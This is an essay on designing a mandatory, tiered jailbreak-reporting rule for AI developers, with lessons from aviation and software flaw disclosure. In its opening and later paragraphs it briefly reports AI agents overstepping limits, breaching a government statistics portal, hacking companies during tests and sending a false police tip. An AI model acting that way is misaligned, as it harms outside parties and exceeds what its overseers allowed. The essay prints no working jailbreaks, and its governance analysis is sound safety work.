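The main argument for a duty to report is that officials would hear about a dangerous jailbreak before anyone used it. Companies have been slow to volunteer bad news about their models. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.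 Neither case involved a jailbreak, but companies would be just as tempted to delay reporting one.

Critics can reply that an early warning is useless to officials who cannot repair the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the similar point that collecting information about AI incidents in general does not by itself reduce risk. This is a good reason to send reports to people who can test other models and warn likely targets, rather than to, say, a state emergency office that would only file them.

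A duty to report could also get warnings to other developers. According to Zou, 15% to 50% of attacks on AI agents also work on other models. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 15% chance of working on each of five other companies' models. The chance that it works on at least one is about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). If the chance for each model is 50%, that rises to about 97%. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because in practice a technique that works on one additional model is more likely to work on others too.

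The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which developers might say already does this, extends only to the Forum's members. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents in October, so that lessons from serious failures would spread beyond one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). A national rule could require a developer to warn foreign competitors but could not make those competitors respond.

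A reporting duty by itself could give developers more incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, although one argument for the duty is that it would correct that incentive. If a developer must report a jailbreak rated CJS-3 to the government but not one rated CJS-2, it has a new reason to choose CJS-2.

Outside audits would help catch jailbreaks that developers underrate. If a developer underrated 10% of the jailbreaks it placed below the threshold, an auditor who checked 30 of those at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one underrated jailbreak (1 − 0.9³⁰). The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, so auditors may soon be able to make these checks.

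Reports could also create a public record of how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies fix them. Bargury (2024), in *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps*, doubts that collecting jailbreaks achieves much. Participants at a large red-teaming event in 2023 reportedly produced more than 17,000 jailbreaking conversations, and people kept finding new jailbreaks at about the same rate. Bargury argues that jailbreaks are expected behaviour, and that companies should limit what an AI application can do and monitor it for misuse.

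That is sound advice for a company building a shop assistant, which can deny the assistant access to other customers' orders. It is less useful when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen. Bargury also wrote that online communities usually jailbreak a new model within minutes, whereas the best-defended models now take experts hours or longer. A public record would show which developers had made their models harder to jailbreak. It would need to include how much each company tested, because otherwise the companies that test most would look the least safe.

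### What a duty to report could damage

A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and spies, and the government that receives it may itself want to use them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited them. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft judged that Chinese hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of this requirement. Although the link is an inference, it is a strong reason to keep the working technique out of government reports. Developers can report which model was affected, what kind of output the jailbreak produced, how often it succeeded and how far the repair has progressed, and officials can ask to see a demonstration on the developer's premises.

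Other affected developers need to know the technique so they can block it. A direct exchange between two companies' security teams creates less risk than a central store of jailbreaks for every model.

A duty to report jailbreaks could also discourage developers from testing for them, as critics of broad state laws feared. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that do not need an urgent response. If a developer already reports its totals every quarter, finding one more minor jailbreak adds little work. The disincentive remains for serious jailbreaks unless the law also requires a minimum amount of testing.

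Liability is harder to deal with because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report of what engineers knew and when could help someone suing the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or credit for good faith.

The US government may be moving that way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that in November the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of critical incidents. If that account is right, the advice would make agency action less likely, but customers and victims could still sue.

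Developers also have reason to fear an overreaction. In June 2026 the government restricted Fable 5 less than a day after Amazon's call. A developer that expects a report to take its product offline will look for reasons to call the jailbreak minor, even if it is promised confidentiality.

### What aviation learned

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Pilots often know about dangerous mistakes that nobody else saw, but they could lose their licences for admitting them. The US Federal Aviation Administration started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

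NASA removes names and other identifying details before analysing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report promptly. By the late 2010s NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, kept the reports confidential and protected staff from punishment if they reported promptly. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Danish air traffic controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. Denmark changed the duty, the confidentiality and the penalties together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. But a duty to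 report seems unlikely to have had the same effect if controllers had still expected punishment.

More reports do not necessarily mean better information. Pilots choose what to report to NASA, and some file mainly to protect themselves from penalties, so NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. The same caution would apply to a count of reported jailbreaks.

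Aviation also separates the people who investigate from those who punish. International rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department contained both the centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards and the bureau that restricted the model, so a developer would have had good reason to worry about being candid.

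The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. A jailbreak report may help an attacker, whereas a report of a near miss on a runway seldom helps anyone cause a crash. Aviation's protection also mostly benefits individuals who made honest mistakes. Giving the same protection to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a much larger concession, especially if the company released a model with weak safeguards to save money. A developer also usually bears little of the harm from a jailbreak, while a pilot who ignores a danger may die in the crash.

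### What software reporting can teach

A rule can keep the number of reports manageable by requiring companies to report a flaw only if attackers are actively exploiting it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this, though manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic. That would be about 1,400 of the 100,000 recorded by mid-November 2026, and the Act covers only those in products sold in the EU. The duty has applied for less than three months, so it is too early to know whether its 24-hour deadline produces useful warnings or hurried guesses.

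Software companies can leave the other 98.6% of flaws to coordinated disclosure, which usually gets a flaw to the company that can fix it. Jailbreaks have no reliable equivalent, so a rule that, like the Act, required reporting only after exploitation would leave most dangerous findings without a dependable way to reach a company that can fix them.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that some financial regulators require firms to review their incidents together and look for common causes. A developer could do the same with minor jailbreaks. Forty harmless bypasses that exploit the same weakness in a classifier may together be a better warning than any one of them.

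*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in several other sectors and recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. That combination suits jailbreaks because the person who finds one often does not work for the developer and has no legal duty to report it.

### Open-weight models

Reporting jailbreaks is much less useful for open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. Developers should assume when they release such a model that someone will jailbreak it, so they learn little from a report that someone has.

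A report can still help companies that run the model for customers, and the developer can use it to improve its next model. Officials can use the report to plan defences if the output reveals an ability they did not know about. But they could learn about the ability sooner by testing the model with its safeguards removed before release.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" and mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps in the law. The rule for open-weight models should also separate the two. Before releasing a model, the developer would report what it can do without any safeguards, and would not have to report each jailbreak afterwards.

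Reports of actual misuse would still be valuable, but they would have to come from victims and independent researchers because the developer has no records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

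A severity threshold based on capability gain would usually exclude a hosted model's jailbreak if an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task, because the jailbreak gives attackers little or nothing new. Some people will object that developers of hosted models would carry most of the reporting burden, although attackers can switch to open-weight models. That objection is strongest in the cases the threshold would usually exclude. As open-weight models improve, fewer hacking jailbreaks would need a report.

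### A tiered rule

The best design makes a jailbreak reportable when there is evidence that someone has used it and it meets a severity threshold, and counts all other jailbreaks in aggregate. The version below would apply to hosted models that, without their safeguards, can give seriously dangerous help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Tier | Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline |
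|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The developer reasonably believes that someone used a jailbreak to get usable help in an attempt to kill or seriously injure people, build a weapon, or break into a computer system without permission | A government technical body, plus the police and likely victims if danger is imminent | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 15 days |
| Serious | No known malicious use, but the jailbreak works in at least 2 of 100 attempts and its most dangerous output earns a high or critical rating | The technical body and other developers whose models may be affected | 72 hours |
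| Routine | Any other repeatable jailbreak in the covered areas | The public, as totals for each severity level with typical repair times | Every three months |

The developer would assess hacking jailbreaks with CJS, including its comparison with tools that attackers already have. For weapons jailbreaks, two qualified reviewers would decide whether the output gives substantial help that people could not get without AI. They would not compare it with the output of other AI models, so a company could not excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to another company's.

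The test of 2 successes in 100 attempts separates repeatable techniques from flukes reasonably well. If attempts are independent, a jailbreak that works on 5% of attempts would have about a 96% chance of passing, and one that works on 0.1% would have about a 0.5% chance. The tester would set the request and the grading method before starting.

The 72 hours would start when the developer reproduces the jailbreak, or five working days after it receives a usable description, whichever comes first. Without the five-day limit, a developer could avoid the duty by not reading its email. The developer would also have to state when the jailbreak first appears in its records, because a deadline that starts at detection does nothing about late detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected only in late September.

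Reports would be confidential and contain no working prompt. If a developer reported on time, regulators could not use the report to penalise it for the weakness, although they could still punish lying or concealment. Victims could still sue. The technical body could not restrict a model, and any emergency restriction by another agency would expire after five days unless test results justified extending it. An outside auditor would check 30 randomly chosen routine jailbreaks from each developer every quarter.

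The 2025 espionage campaign would have counted as urgent, and AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would probably have counted as serious. The two low-severity techniques in the CERT Coordination Center's notice would have gone into the quarterly totals. Nobody would have had to report the swearing chatbot or the maths tutor's answer sheet.

A regulator could judge the rule after a year by three results. If auditors find that developers underrated more than one in ten routine jailbreaks, outsiders should take over the ratings. If fewer than one in five serious reports leads anyone to test, repair or warn about something, the threshold is too low. If developers' own testing declines, the duty to report is discouraging them from looking for jailbreaks.

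The strongest objection is that the rule depends on a severity rating made when people know least about the jailbreak and disagree most about it. If the rule had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic could have scored Amazon's finding 0 for capability gain and added it to a quarterly total. Amazon could still have called the White House, and officials would have had no more independent evidence than they did.

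An amendment would partly address this by requiring the developer to send both ratings to the technical body within the same 72 hours if the person who found the jailbreak rates it high or critical and the developer does not. Amazon's finding would then have reached people able to repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models and attempt harder targets.

The amendment would also let researchers force a report by exaggerating. In the earlier example, 1,615 of the 1,700 techniques fell below the threshold. If researchers insisted on a higher rating for a tenth of those, reports would rise from 85 to about 250, and the technical body would spend most of its time on jailbreaks that probably did not need its attention.
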